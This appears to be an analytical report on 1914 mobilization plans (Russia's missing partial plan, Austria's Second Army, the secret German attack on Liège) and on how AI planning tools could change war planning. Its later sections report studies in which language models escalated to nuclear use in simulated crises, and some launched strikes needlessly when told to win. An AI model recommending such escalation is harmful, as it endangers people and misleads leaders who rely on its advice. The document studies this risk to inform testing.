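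Two other facts count against deliberate omission. Yanushkevich asked for the partial plan on 24 July, which he would hardly have done if he had been hiding its absence. Any plot would have had to be the work of his subordinates or predecessors, who would have had to deceive him as well as the ministers. The staff was also working on a system that would let each district mobilize separately. This would have given the Tsar the freedom that the officers supposedly wanted to deny him, although they may have been developing the system for efficiency.

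The expectation that Germany would fight therefore explains most of the evidence, with limited staff time as a contributing cause. Officers may have omitted a partial plan deliberately, but their workload and their belief that it was useless are enough to explain why they neglected it. Even if they acted in good faith, the Tsar was left without the option. He and his generals disagreed about whether Germany would stay out, which was largely a political question, and the generals had in effect settled it years earlier when they decided which schedules to write.

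McMeekin has a different reason for doubting that civilians were the victims. He calls the partial mobilization a diplomatic trick, meant to show France and Britain that Russia was giving Germany no excuse for war. According to a review of his book in the magazine Berfrois, he concludes that Sazonov knew perfectly well that the army could not carry it out. He may be right about Sazonov, but the Tsar seems to have wanted the partial mobilization for its own sake. Nicholas stopped a general mobilization order minutes before it was to be sent and took personal responsibility for replacing it, against the advice of his generals.

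### Would a partial plan have kept the peace?

If Yanushkevich had had a finished plan for partial mobilization on 24 July, with new destinations for the Moscow and Kazan units and a list of reservists to leave at home, the generals would have lost their best argument against the Tsar's decision. He might well have kept to that decision on the 30th.

Germany might have gone to war even without Russia's general mobilization. Its foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told the Russians on 29 July that if they mobilized against Austria-Hungary, Germany would have to mobilize against them. Van Evera concludes that Germany apparently decided to attack after learning of the partial mobilization and before it knew of the general one. He thinks the general mobilization was sufficient to cause the war but not necessary. Fritz Fischer also thought that Germany would have gone to war without it. According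 to Manfried Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, Leopold Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, wanted both Austria-Hungary and Germany to respond to a partial Russian mobilization by mobilizing completely.

But the same news had also turned Bethmann toward negotiation. Trachtenberg, in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, thinks it pulled him both toward a settlement and toward fighting before Russia got any stronger. Trachtenberg finds it easy to imagine that the pull toward a settlement could have prevailed.

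The eighteen hours of actual partial mobilization are a poor test of whether a partial plan would have reassured Berlin, because Russia had begun preparatory measures on 25 and 26 July. The French ambassador reported that these included the Warsaw, Vilna and St. Petersburg districts, all of which faced Germany. Research by Anthony Heywood and Bruce Menning, which Tarasov summarizes, has found that Russia sent no units toward the border on 24 and 25 July. Still, German intelligence was watching Russia prepare on both fronts while it announced mobilization on only one. A partial plan would have reassured Berlin only if Russia had also stopped these preparations, which its generals would have resisted even more strongly than partial mobilization.

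Dobrorolsky wrote that the war was already certain after the meetings of 24 and 25 July, and historians often quote him as if he meant that the Russian government had decided on it. Tarasov traces this partly to the translations. The French and German versions use the word "decided", and the English ones follow them, but the Russian phrase is impersonal and closer to "a foregone conclusion". It could even mean that Germany had settled the question. Dobrorolsky was also not consistently fatalistic. Trachtenberg notes that he thought other men leading the Russian army could have avoided war in 1914.

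If Russia had had a partial mobilization plan ready, it would most likely have delayed general mobilization by a few days. Grey's proposal of 31 July would then have reached Berlin before news of a Russian general mobilization. That would have improved the chances of a settlement, but Germany would still have feared Russian rearmament, and Austria-Hungary would still have been determined to punish Serbia.

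### Austria-Hungary's Second Army

Austria-Hungary had the kind of choice that Russia lacked. Its planners had divided the army into three groups. The largest would go to Galicia to face Russia, and a small one would go to the Serbian border. The third, mostly the Second Army, would help defeat Serbia if Serbia fought alone, or go to Galicia if Russia came in.

Conrad, the chief of staff, needed to know by the fifth day of mobilization whether Russia would fight. Until then, according to Rauchensteiner, the army could stop or reroute the trains without losing much time. The first day of mobilization was 28 July, so the deadline was 1 August. Conrad sent the Second Army toward Serbia. News of Russia's general mobilization reached Vienna on 31 July, one day before the deadline.

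On paper this was just in time. But when Conrad asked his railway officers about turning the Second Army around, they told him it would throw the whole rail network into confusion. The trains continued to the Serbian border, where the troops got out, waited, and later boarded other trains for Galicia. Some were drawn into the fighting in Serbia first. Most reached Galicia around the end of August, after the great battles there had begun, and the Austrians lost the provincial capital, Lemberg, early in September.

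The timetable was only partly to blame. Conrad had wanted a war with Serbia for years, and by 29 July he already knew that Russia was mobilizing against his country. Trachtenberg notes that when Moltke asked the Austrians at the last minute to use their main strength against Russia instead of splitting it, they refused. A commander who prefers one branch of a plan may wait for certainty before switching to the other, even when waiting uses up the time he has left to switch.

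The two plans failed at different points. The Tsar could not get the option he wanted, while Conrad had two options but could not easily switch once he had chosen one. Adding an option does not by itself make switching easier, because that depends on where the trains are when the order changes. If planning had taken less work, a subject for a later section, the Russian staff might have had a partial mobilization plan ready. To make it safe to use, the staff would also have needed to keep the Warsaw regiments' reservists at home and the northern lines clear until the Tsar knew what Germany would do. Conrad could similarly have held the Second Army at a junction from which it could still go to either front, but this would have delayed his attack on Serbia, and he was unwilling to wait.

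## Leaders who did not know what the plan contained: the attack on Liège

The Tsar knew which mobilization he wanted but could not get it. Bethmann, the German chancellor, apparently learned only the day before mobilization that the German plan included a surprise attack on Liège, a city in neutral Belgium, on the river Meuse near the German border.

### Why the army wanted Liège at once

The main railway from Germany to Brussels and Paris ran through Liège, and a ring of twelve forts protected the city. Because Moltke had decided not to invade the Netherlands, the two armies on his right wing had to pass through the narrow gap between the Dutch border and the hills of the Ardennes, where Liège lay. *August 3, 1914*, a page on a website about the campaign, dates the plan to seize the city to 1911 and attributes it to the decision to avoid Dutch territory. The main western advance was to begin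 only when the right wing had assembled around Liège.

The army also needed the railway intact, because its supplies would come by train. Belgian engineers could wreck a tunnel or a bridge in one night. In a passage that Van Evera quotes, Moltke wrote before the war that the advance would hardly be possible without Liège. He thought the army could take the city only by attacking at once, before the Belgians fortified the ground between the forts.

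If Germany mobilized, Belgium would mobilize too and strengthen Liège as a normal part of doing so, making the city harder to take each day. This is one of two reasons Van Evera gives for saying that Germany had no plan simply to mobilize, only a plan to mobilize and attack. The other is that Germany could mobilize faster than its enemies and would lose this advantage by waiting. The second reason alone would have pushed the generals to attack within weeks, but because of Liège they had to attack within days.

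The troops bound for Liège were free to cross the border from nine in the morning on 4 August, 64 hours after the Kaiser ordered mobilization. The main armies did not finish assembling until about 13 August. Someone who knew the general plan but not about the attack on Liège could have expected almost two weeks between the mobilization order and the first serious fighting.

### The attack, 4 to 16 August

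On 2 August Germany demanded free passage through Belgium, and Belgium refused the next day. Moltke still hoped that the Belgians would come to terms. That afternoon General Otto von Emmich, who commanded the attacking force, forbade his men to cross the border without a written order.

The Belgians had heard about the German preparations around Aachen and began their demolitions before the invasion. Their dynamite was old and weak, and the main bridge at Visé, north of Liège, took two attempts to demolish. But they blocked the tunnel at Nasproue, on the double-track line from Aachen that the Germans needed most.

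Emmich's six brigades had left without waiting for their reservists, at roughly half their wartime strength. Estimates of his force range from about 30,000 men to almost 60,000, and the lower figure fits half-strength brigades better. The General Staff had expected a garrison of about 6,000 soldiers and 3,000 civic guards, but it numbered about 32,000.

On the night of 5 August the brigades tried to pass between the forts. Most failed, and one retreated after losing 1,180 men. In the center, General Erich Ludendorff, who had come as an observer, took over a brigade that had lost its commander and led it to the heights above the city. The Germans entered Liège on 7 August, and Ludendorff bluffed the men in the citadel into surrendering. Most of the forts held out until heavy siege guns arrived, and the last surrendered on 16 August.

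The Germans captured the city with important railway bridges still standing, which Belgian engineers would probably have destroyed given another week. But the Germans could not use the main line from Aachen until 15 August, and the heavy guns took most of the forts. Historians estimate that Liège delayed the German advance by anywhere from zero to five days, with two estimates of 48 hours.

Secrecy may have made the plan worse, because hardly anyone could question the estimate of the garrison. According to *August 3, 1914*, only the General Staff knew the plan existed, and the officers who had to carry it out learned what it involved as they went along. The page describes the plan as built on wishful thinking.

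### What Bethmann and the Kaiser knew

Many accounts do not distinguish between knowing that the army would march through Belgium and knowing that it would attack Liège almost at once. Bethmann knew about the march before the war. Stein's finding that political leaders approved the army's operational planning points to this, and so does Bethmann's conduct on the night of 29 July, when he asked the British ambassador for a promise of neutrality and would not rule out operations in Belgium. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the navy minister, later complained that on the 29th German diplomats had given Britain and Belgium several days' warning of the attack, presumably referring to this conversation.

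The planned attack on Liège was more secret. In 1984 Van Evera, citing three earlier historians, wrote that Bethmann, Tirpitz and "possibly even the Kaiser" were unaware of it. In later lecture notes, *The Origins of the First World War, Part I*, he wrote that Bethmann learned of it on 31 July, crediting the historians Ernest May and Samuel Williamson. He listed this as part of one of several possible explanations of the war. The two statements are compatible if the earlier one describes the years before the crisis.

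If the date is right, Bethmann knew about the planned attack on Liège when he approved the mobilization of 1 August. But he had managed almost the whole crisis without knowing about it, including the promise of support to Austria-Hungary early in July. On 29 July Moltke (1914), in a memorandum published as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, pressed him to mobilize against Russia and accepted that France would probably enter the war too. Bethmann had to weigh this advice without knowing that a mobilization order would send troops against a Belgian fortress three days later.

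The evidence that the Kaiser did not know is weaker. *August 3, 1914* states as fact that the staff took special care to keep the secret from him because he gossiped, but Van Evera says only that he may not have known.

German institutions made this secrecy easy. Mombauer explains that the General Staff drew up the mobilization plan each year and that the Kaiser's personal command of the army helped keep civilians out of military affairs. The chancellor had to sign a declaration of war, but he had no similar control over a plan that would make war almost unavoidable. The army and navy could not coordinate their strategy, which makes it easier to believe that Tirpitz did not know about the Liège attack. Wilhelm Groener, a German general, admitted in his memoirs that officers had let their hostility to politicians and diplomats go too far.

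Historians disagree about whether Bethmann's ignorance mattered. One explanation in Van Evera's notes is that Bethmann let the crisis continue because he did not understand how quickly it could turn into war. If Copeland is right that Germany's leaders preferred a continental war to any settlement, better information would have changed little. Trachtenberg, in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, argues that everyone understood that Germany's strategy depended on speed and that Germany could not wait while Russia prepared. Bethmann's remark about having to strike at once suggests that he understood the general danger and was mistaken mainly about how many days he would have. That mistake could still have affected his decisions, because he did not press Vienna hard to negotiate until the early hours of 30 July.

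The secret also misled people abroad. Van Evera's notes list it as one reason Britain warned Germany so late. Grey, the British foreign secretary, wrote afterward that he had thought Russian and French mobilization were reasonable precautions. He might have tried harder to delay the Russians if he had known that German mobilization would lead to an attack on Belgium within three days.

### Sazonov's secret mobilization

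The red call-up posters reportedly astonished the Russian foreign ministry, which suggests a different kind of ignorance. Sazonov knew what he was recommending on 30 July but apparently misunderstood how the army would do it. His ministry's record shows that he wanted to mobilize "as far as possible secretly" and without a public announcement, to avoid worsening relations with Germany. The French ambassador likewise told Paris that Russia had decided to begin in secret. But the first rumors reached Berlin late that evening.

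Sazonov's memoirs suggest why he thought secrecy was possible. He believed that Germany could quietly call up many of its reservists by sending them personal notices, and he may have supposed that Russia could do something similar. The story of the posters is weaker evidence, since Albertini took it from a writer who was quoting someone else.

Sazonov meant to deceive the Germans, so his conduct cannot be explained only by the soldiers' failure to inform him. Trachtenberg notes that on 29 July Sazonov solemnly and falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. His mistake was to think that an army could call up millions of men without the Germans noticing.

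### Would AI make plans harder to understand?

As at Liège, a leader can approve an order without knowing what its first irreversible act is or when it will happen. Either kind of ignorance can do harm on its own. The troops who occupied Luxembourg could still have left, but no order could undo the deaths at Liège, and the invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the war.

An AI-written plan could be much harder to understand than Moltke's. Planners write branches to cover different events, such as an enemy's surrender or the loss of a bridge. Each two-way branch can double the number of routes through a plan, so 20 of them may create 2²⁰ routes, or about a million. The first irreversible act could be different on each route. In 1914 a few officers knew what would happen at Liège and could have told Bethmann if he had asked. If AI drafted most of the branches, there might be no officer who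 knew them all.

However, a computer can easily search a million routes if the plan is stored as a list of steps, with the time and conditions for each and a mark on every step that cannot be undone. The leader needs to know the shortest time from the order to the first irreversible act on any route, and what would put the forces on that route. An average would be misleading, because a plan could leave ten days for diplomacy on nearly every route and six hours on one.

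Such a search depends on the irreversible steps being marked correctly. A staff officer might describe the occupation of Luxembourg as "securing the railways" and not mark it, so people outside the planning staff should decide which steps count as irreversible. A language model's summary could also leave out a step. The search should therefore use the version of the plan that the forces will carry out, and each answer should cite a particular step in it.

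Simulation could help a leader see what might happen after each step, but its results would depend on the planners' assumptions. A simulation of the Liège attack with 9,000 defenders would probably have predicted a quick success. It would have been more useful to run it again with 20,000 and then 30,000 defenders to find the number at which the attack failed.

Neither tool would help a leader whom the armed forces did not allow to use it. Moltke could have told Bethmann about Liège in one sentence, without any such tool. Staffs have also kept nuclear plans from civilian officials, as a later section describes. AI would therefore probably leave leaders more ignorant if they relied on staff briefings, but could leave them better informed if they had the right to question the plan directly.

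### What a leader should see before approving a plan

Leaders may not know what to ask. It probably never occurred to Sazonov to ask about posters. A fixed list of disclosures would spare them from having to guess. For the German plan of 1914, it might have looked like this:

- The first irreversible act on each route, in ordinary words: an attack on a Belgian city.
- The shortest time between the order and that act: 64 hours.
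- Whether the act needs another order, and how late a halt would still work: Emmich's troops needed a written order to cross the border, so a halt was possible until the morning of 4 August.
- What outsiders will notice, and when: the Belgians would probably see troops gathering around Aachen before the attack.
- How other governments are likely to respond: Belgium would fortify Liège and destroy its railways, and Britain might enter the war.
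- Which assumptions the act depends on: a garrison of about 9,000.
- What it would cost to leave the act out: probably the railway bridges at Liège, and some days' delay in the advance on France.
- What has changed since the leader last approved the plan: the staff added the attack on Liège in 1911.

Moltke had a real reason for secrecy, since a leak would have given the Belgians time to prepare. But he could have told the chancellor without telling the whole cabinet. Telling him would have been of much use only in peacetime, because by 31 July 1914 the army had no other deployment ready. If Bethmann had seen such a list in 1911, he could have asked for a second plan in which the army mobilized and then waited at the border, and the generals would have had to explain to him why they thought that too dangerous.

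## Why prepared plans tend to begin with an attack

Other European powers besides Germany also planned to open a war with an attack. According to Van Evera, every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913, meaning that its army prepared to win by invading the enemy rather than by holding its own ground, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defenders stronger. Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, argues that the defender's advantage should have made Europe very stable. One explanation for why armies still chose offense is that an attack is easier to plan than a defense.

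### The attacker writes the script

An attacker chooses the day, the place and the units, so its staff can write the opening moves in peacetime and drill the troops in them. A defender has to prepare for whatever the enemy chooses. Suppose four roads cross a border, and the attacker will send its main force down one and a diversion down another. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 possible attacks. The attacker's staff has to prepare only one, but the defender's staff should ideally have an answer to all twelve. A staff that needs a year to write one set of train schedules cannot write twelve, so it may prefer to attack first and make the enemy react.

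The idea fits a wider theory of how organizations cope with uncertainty. The political scientist Barry Posen tested that theory on France, Britain and Germany between the world wars in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984). Armies face more uncertainty than most government agencies. One reason, according to the Niskanen Center's summary of a later essay by Posen, is that soldiers have few chances to practice their work realistically. Unlike a fire brigade, which fights real fires every month, an army may go thirty years without a war. Posen and Snyder both thought such an organization would like attacking because it could fight the battle it had rehearsed, while a defender might have to improvise.

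Before the war, the German general Friedrich von Bernhardi wrote that the larger an army was, the longer its defensive measures would take, because large masses of men are hard to move. Van Evera finds this logic forced, and attackers have to move masses of men too. But Bernhardi was partly right, because the attacker's staff has already scheduled its trains, while the defender may need to send reserves somewhere it did not expect.

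Armies may also like attacking because quick victories bring them money and prestige. This is a separate explanation, since the motive would exist even if planning took no effort.

Some cases fit the planning argument badly. Joffre had decided to attack without a detailed plan for the attack. He later described France's Plan XVII as a plan for assembling the army, with no fixed idea about the battle beyond "a full determination to take the offensive".

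Schlieffen may be another exception to this pattern. The historian Terence Holmes, whose argument Michael Belil discusses in The Strategy Bridge, argues that Schlieffen meant his attack through Belgium only for a war against France alone. The attack needed 48.5 army corps, which would have left nothing to face Russia. For a war on two fronts, Holmes argues, Schlieffen intended to wait for the enemy to attack and then counterattack. Moltke then attacked through Belgium with 34 corps, trusting speed and surprise to make up the difference. Snyder, however, thinks Schlieffen did plan to open a two-front war with an all-out attack on France. If Holmes is right, the German staff's routines allowed it to plan for an enemy who moved first.

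The French army of the 1930s is evidence both for and against the idea that detailed planning favors attack. It believed in tightly scripted battles, yet it planned to defend. It could do so partly because the Maginot Line blocked some invasion routes, which reduced the number of attacks it had to plan for. In 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes, where the French had prepared least. Ease of planning probably pushes a staff toward attack, but a government can counter that if it is willing to pay for fortifications.

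### How belief in attack made plans rigid

Van Evera also argues that belief in the offensive made plans inflexible. A general who improvises will probably leave some stretch of frontier thinly held for several days. He expects to lose a few villages there if he thinks defenders are strong, but a province or the war if he thinks attackers are. The more a minister believed in the power of attack, the harder it was for him to overrule a warning like the one Russia's generals gave Sazonov about partial mobilization.

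The same belief also left fewer plans to choose from. Van Evera thinks that if officers had understood how strong defenders were, they would have leaned toward flexible plans for limited deployments on a single frontier. The war might then have stayed in the Balkans or eastern Europe.

Van Evera's argument is plausible, but it works best for borders that already had some troops, where a delay would have meant a weaker defense rather than none. Machine guns and trenches can't protect a border without troops, so even a Russian general with great faith in trenches could have worried about an unmanned border.

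### Allies and the expectation of a long war

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 1986 that alliances gave governments good reasons to plan attacks. An army that only guards its own border cannot help an ally on the other side of Europe. If Russia had stayed behind its frontier in August 1914, Germany could have sent almost its whole army against France and dealt with Russia afterward. France therefore wanted Russia to invade East Prussia quickly, and Russia did.

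Sagan's argument explains the Russian offensive better than the German one. Russia had to rescue France only because both countries expected Germany to attack France first. Germany also had an ally to protect, Austria-Hungary, but attacking Russia would have helped the Austrians more directly than attacking Belgium.

Keir Lieber, another political scientist, argued in 2007 that Germany's leaders had not expected a short and easy war, so a naive faith in attack could not explain their decision. Moltke had warned the Kaiser years earlier that a war with France would be long and exhausting. But Van Evera quotes the Bavarian envoy in Berlin, who reported during the July crisis that the General Staff expected to beat France within four weeks. Lieber's objection applies mainly to Van Evera's account, which requires the generals to have believed in attack. It matters less to the planning argument,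 since a staff can find an attack easy to plan without expecting an easy victory.

### Would an AI planner remove the bias?

The planning argument assumes that a defender must prepare for many possible enemy moves, that each plan takes a lot of work, and that an army fights well only when it has rehearsed.

AI most clearly weakens the assumption that plans take a lot of work to prepare. A staff with a good AI planner might draft answers to all twelve attacks in an afternoon, although preparing a plan involves more than drafting it, as the next section explains. The attacker can use AI too, and may find a thirteenth route. AI would change rehearsal least, because soldiers cannot drill for everything and a reserve division can be in only one place at a time, however many plans the army has stored on a computer. The defender also has to recognize which attack is coming before it can choose the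 right plan. Faster planning would therefore remove the defender's clerical disadvantage but leave most of its physical one.

Faster replanning should also make improvisation less dangerous, because a staff could close a gap in the frontier sooner. This would help a minister only if the generals trusted the new plan. Officers who thought a gap of a few hours could lose the war might still refuse to leave one.

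Even if planning took no effort, an AI planner could acquire a preference for attack from the text it learned from. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the available writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts seldom reach the training data. Older military writing has similar problems. Ferdinand Foch, a French general, claimed to prove mathematically that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference is 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and the calculation doesn't account for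 the attackers running across an open field. A model trained on enough writing like this could repeat Foch's conclusion without the flawed arithmetic behind it.

Scoring could have the same effect. Suppose a developer trains a planner to maximize the number of targets destroyed in the first three days. A plan to wait behind a river scores zero until the enemy arrives, and it scores zero overall if the defenses deter the enemy from attacking.

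### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign-policy decisions for invented nations in simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated significantly at the start. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally chose a violent or nuclear action.

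Those models are now old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a more elaborate game between two nuclear powers. The models played 21 games over 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

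Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. The 20 include any game in which a model chose a tactical strike or a higher option. Two of the higher options are threats, so models may have used nuclear weapons in fewer games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

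The rules also favored aggression. The player who chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a bigger gap between the two actions meant a bigger gain. Players could not hold territory by fortifying it. Threats against cities counted for much less until someone crossed the tactical threshold, which gave players a reason to cross it. In one scenario, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers behind them, though they also saw the results of earlier turns. Payne's game in effect rewarded attack the way many generals of 1914 believed real war did, and the models' aggression may have been a sensible response to it.

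League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found much less aggression under different rules. The two, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and could describe any move they liked. They avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game differed from Payne's in its goals and in having no fixed list of moves, and they say they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

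In a set of Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game, which suggests a learned script. An AI planner following such a script would produce an offensive that no staff officer had chosen.

Telling some models to win can be enough to make them attack needlessly. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models one decision in what the prompt presented as an academic game. Each model advised a country that could win at once by destroying a rival with nuclear weapons, with no possible retaliation. In one version, the country was already certain to win without them. Across 30 English-language runs per model, four models still launched every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. The instruction to win is therefore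 not enough to predict the advice, which can also depend on the model and even the language.

The largest of these studies found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time.

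Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). This difference may partly reflect published doctrine. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. If models do follow published doctrine, a planner that had learned from an army's offensive manuals might well follow those.

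### From choosing a move to drafting a plan

In all these experiments, a model chose or recommended a leader's next move. No model had to draft a war plan with supplies, timings and responses to the enemy, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about planning tools. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide information about models, not about how people would behave in a war.

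The games are still useful for finding what affects a model's advice. Goals, deadlines, lists of options and languages all seem able to change it, and an army could vary each of them before buying a tool. Repeating a test many times would reveal inconsistency but not a bias present in every run. To detect such a bias, League and Dawson recommend comparing the models' choices with an outside benchmark, such as the mathematically best strategy in a simple game or the choices of human players.

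Researchers could test the planning argument by giving an automated planning tool a map on which defense is clearly the better choice. They would ask it for plans to protect a border against one possible attack, then four, then twelve, and measure the share of plans that began by crossing the border. If that share rose with the number of possible attacks, automation would not have removed the defender's difficulty in preparing for many of them. The researchers could then change the goal from protecting the border to defeating the enemy, or reward the tool for targets destroyed. If its plans began with an attack only after those changes, the bias would have come from the people who set the goal and the score.

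## What it costs to make a war plan, and what changes when planning is cheap

Besides drafting a war plan, a government has to find the ships, store the fuel, get permission to use other countries' ports and drill the troops. AI can add to a leader's options only as far as it makes these tasks easier too.

### How the United States makes an operation plan

The president and the secretary of defense decide which wars the United States should plan for, and the regional commands write most of the plans. Central Command, for example, covers the Middle East. Its staff starts with mission analysis, working out what the problem is before proposing a solution. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) describes how officers do this. They read the orders and intelligence reports, list their tasks, limits, assumptions and risks, and restate the mission in one sentence. The staff then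 drafts several courses of action, plays each against an imagined enemy in a wargame and compares the results. The commander picks one, and the staff writes it out in full, with annexes on subjects such as intelligence and supply.

A full operation plan also needs a deployment schedule, which the Pentagon calls time-phased force and deployment data. Each line covers one unit or shipment, and a plan for a large war has thousands of lines. The line for a truck company in Georgia would give the number of soldiers, the weight and size of the trucks, the port they leave from, whether they go by sea or air, the port where they land, and the earliest and latest days they may arrive. US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo for all the other commands, checks whether it has enough ships and aircraft. If it does not, planners have to delay some units, and then perhaps others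 that cannot fight without them.

Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* lists some of the information planners need, including how much weight a road bridge can carry and how many spare parts are in stock. Much of this information is stored in old computer systems that do not work together, and officers spend hundreds of hours collecting it before they can analyze anything.

A plan for a whole theater of war can take up to two years to make, according to Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026). Scale AI sells planning software, so it has a reason to make the old method look slow, but the figure is close to the one Pentagon planners used in the 2000s. The company's executives told The Washington Times (2026) that such plans are often obsolete by the time they are printed. To save effort, commands leave many plans as "concept plans", which lack a complete deployment schedule, so the staff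 has to finish the schedule during a crisis.

### Rewriting the Iraq plan, 2001 to 2003

In late November 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, told General Tommy Franks of Central Command to revise the plan for a war with Iraq. According to Bob Woodward's *Plan of Attack* (2004), the existing plan, 1003-98, called for about 500,000 troops and roughly seven months to move them before the attack. Rumsfeld thought the force was far too large and the buildup far too slow.

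Franks briefed President George W. Bush on a first revision within about a month. Over the next year his staff wrote one version that began with a large buildup, another that began with a small force while the rest were still on their way, and a hybrid of the two. The invasion started on 20 March 2003 with far fewer ground troops than the old plan required, and Baghdad fell three weeks later. Under constant pressure from above, the staff had replaced the old plan in sixteen months and had usable drafts much sooner.

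Bush could now attack at short notice and build up forces while diplomats were still negotiating at the United Nations. Rumsfeld also refused to approve the whole deployment schedule at once. He released units in batches, partly to avoid revealing through one enormous order that the United States had decided on war. No European leader in 1914 had that much control over the pace of a mobilization.

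But the schedule had coordinated the deployment of combat units and their support. Army logisticians complained afterward that truck and supply units arrived late or out of order, and that some reservists had only days to report. The troops still reached Baghdad, but were short of transport on the way.

The revised plan also called for the 4th Infantry Division to invade northern Iraq from Turkey. The division's equipment was already on ships in the eastern Mediterranean when Turkey's parliament failed to approve the deployment on 1 March. Central Command could change the plan on paper quickly, and it dropped about a thousand paratroopers into the north late that month. But the ships still had to sail through the Suez Canal to Kuwait, and most of the division entered Iraq after Baghdad had fallen.

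Planning for the occupation suffered most, because Franks's staff spent most of its effort on the invasion. In 1999 Central Command had run a wargame called Desert Crossing on what might follow Saddam Hussein's fall. Anthony Zinni, who commanded it then, later said that when he suggested reusing the wargame, nobody there had heard of it. More staff time probably wouldn't have helped much, because senior officials expected a short occupation and did not want to hear that it would need a larger army. The rewriting made the plan fit what its sponsors wanted, including their mistakes. It also removed an obstacle to war, since a president has more reason to hesitate when a plan requires seven months and half a million troops.

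### Which plans are worth making?

A simple model shows why a staff prepares some plans and not others. Let *p* be the chance that a plan will be needed, *g* the gain from having it ready instead of improvising, and *c* the planning cost. The staff should prepare the plan when

p × g > c

Suppose there are five possible crises, and a ready plan is worth 100 units in any of them.

| Chance needed (p) | Expected gain (p × g) | Worth making at c = 15? | Worth making at c = 1.5? |
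|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | 10 | No | Yes |
| 0.05 | 5 | No | Yes |
| 0.02 | 2 | No | Yes |

When each plan takes a tenth of the effort, the staff prepares five plans instead of two, and its total effort falls from 30 units to 7.5. If at most one of the crises can happen, the chance that a crisis occurs and the staff has a plan for it rises from 70 to 87 percent. The three extra plans add only 17 percentage points because they cover unlikely crises, though those may be the ones where leaders most need help.

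The model fits Moltke's decision to drop the Great Eastern Deployment. He thought *p* was very low for that plan, and he might have kept it if *c* had been lower.

The model changes once forces have begun to move. Suppose that abandoning the current plan then loses 40 units through wasted time and misplaced troops, and that *q* is the chance that a different plan is now the right one. If the other plan is ready, switching to it is worthwhile only when q × 100 > 40, or *q* > 0.4. This threshold does not depend on the resources needed to make a plan, so cutting them to a tenth leaves it at 0.4.

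Easier planning helps a little if nobody has written the other plan. It lowers the total penalty for changing plans from 55 units to 41.5, so leaders who put *q* at 0.5 would change plans instead of staying with the first one. But 40 of the remaining 41.5 units come from ships and troops being in the wrong place, as the 4th Infantry Division's equipment was in 2003. A staff can reduce that part by designing plans that share their opening moves, and easier drafting might give the staff time to look for such designs.

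### Thunderforge and the 36 percent

The best-known American attempt to reduce the work of planning is Thunderforge. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, awarded Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to get it first. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* reported that the military wanted tools that could summarize large amounts of information, draft operation plans and orders, and wargame courses of action. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command soon brought Thunderforge into an annual exercise and was using a language model to assess courses of action.

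Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an eBook, claims a 36 percent cut in "strategic and operational planning time." The fullest account of the test behind this number is *Media Monitor* (2026), a short summary of a Breaking Defense item about the same eBook. It says "a leading defense research organization" found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups.

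The control groups are encouraging, but neither account names the organization or gives the number of teams, the task or the method of judging quality. The result also concerned only mission analysis, while the advertisement applies it to planning in general. If "36 percent faster" means 36 percent less time, a week-long analysis would take about four and a half days. That would be useful in a crisis, but it would hardly shorten a two-year planning cycle unless the other steps also sped up.

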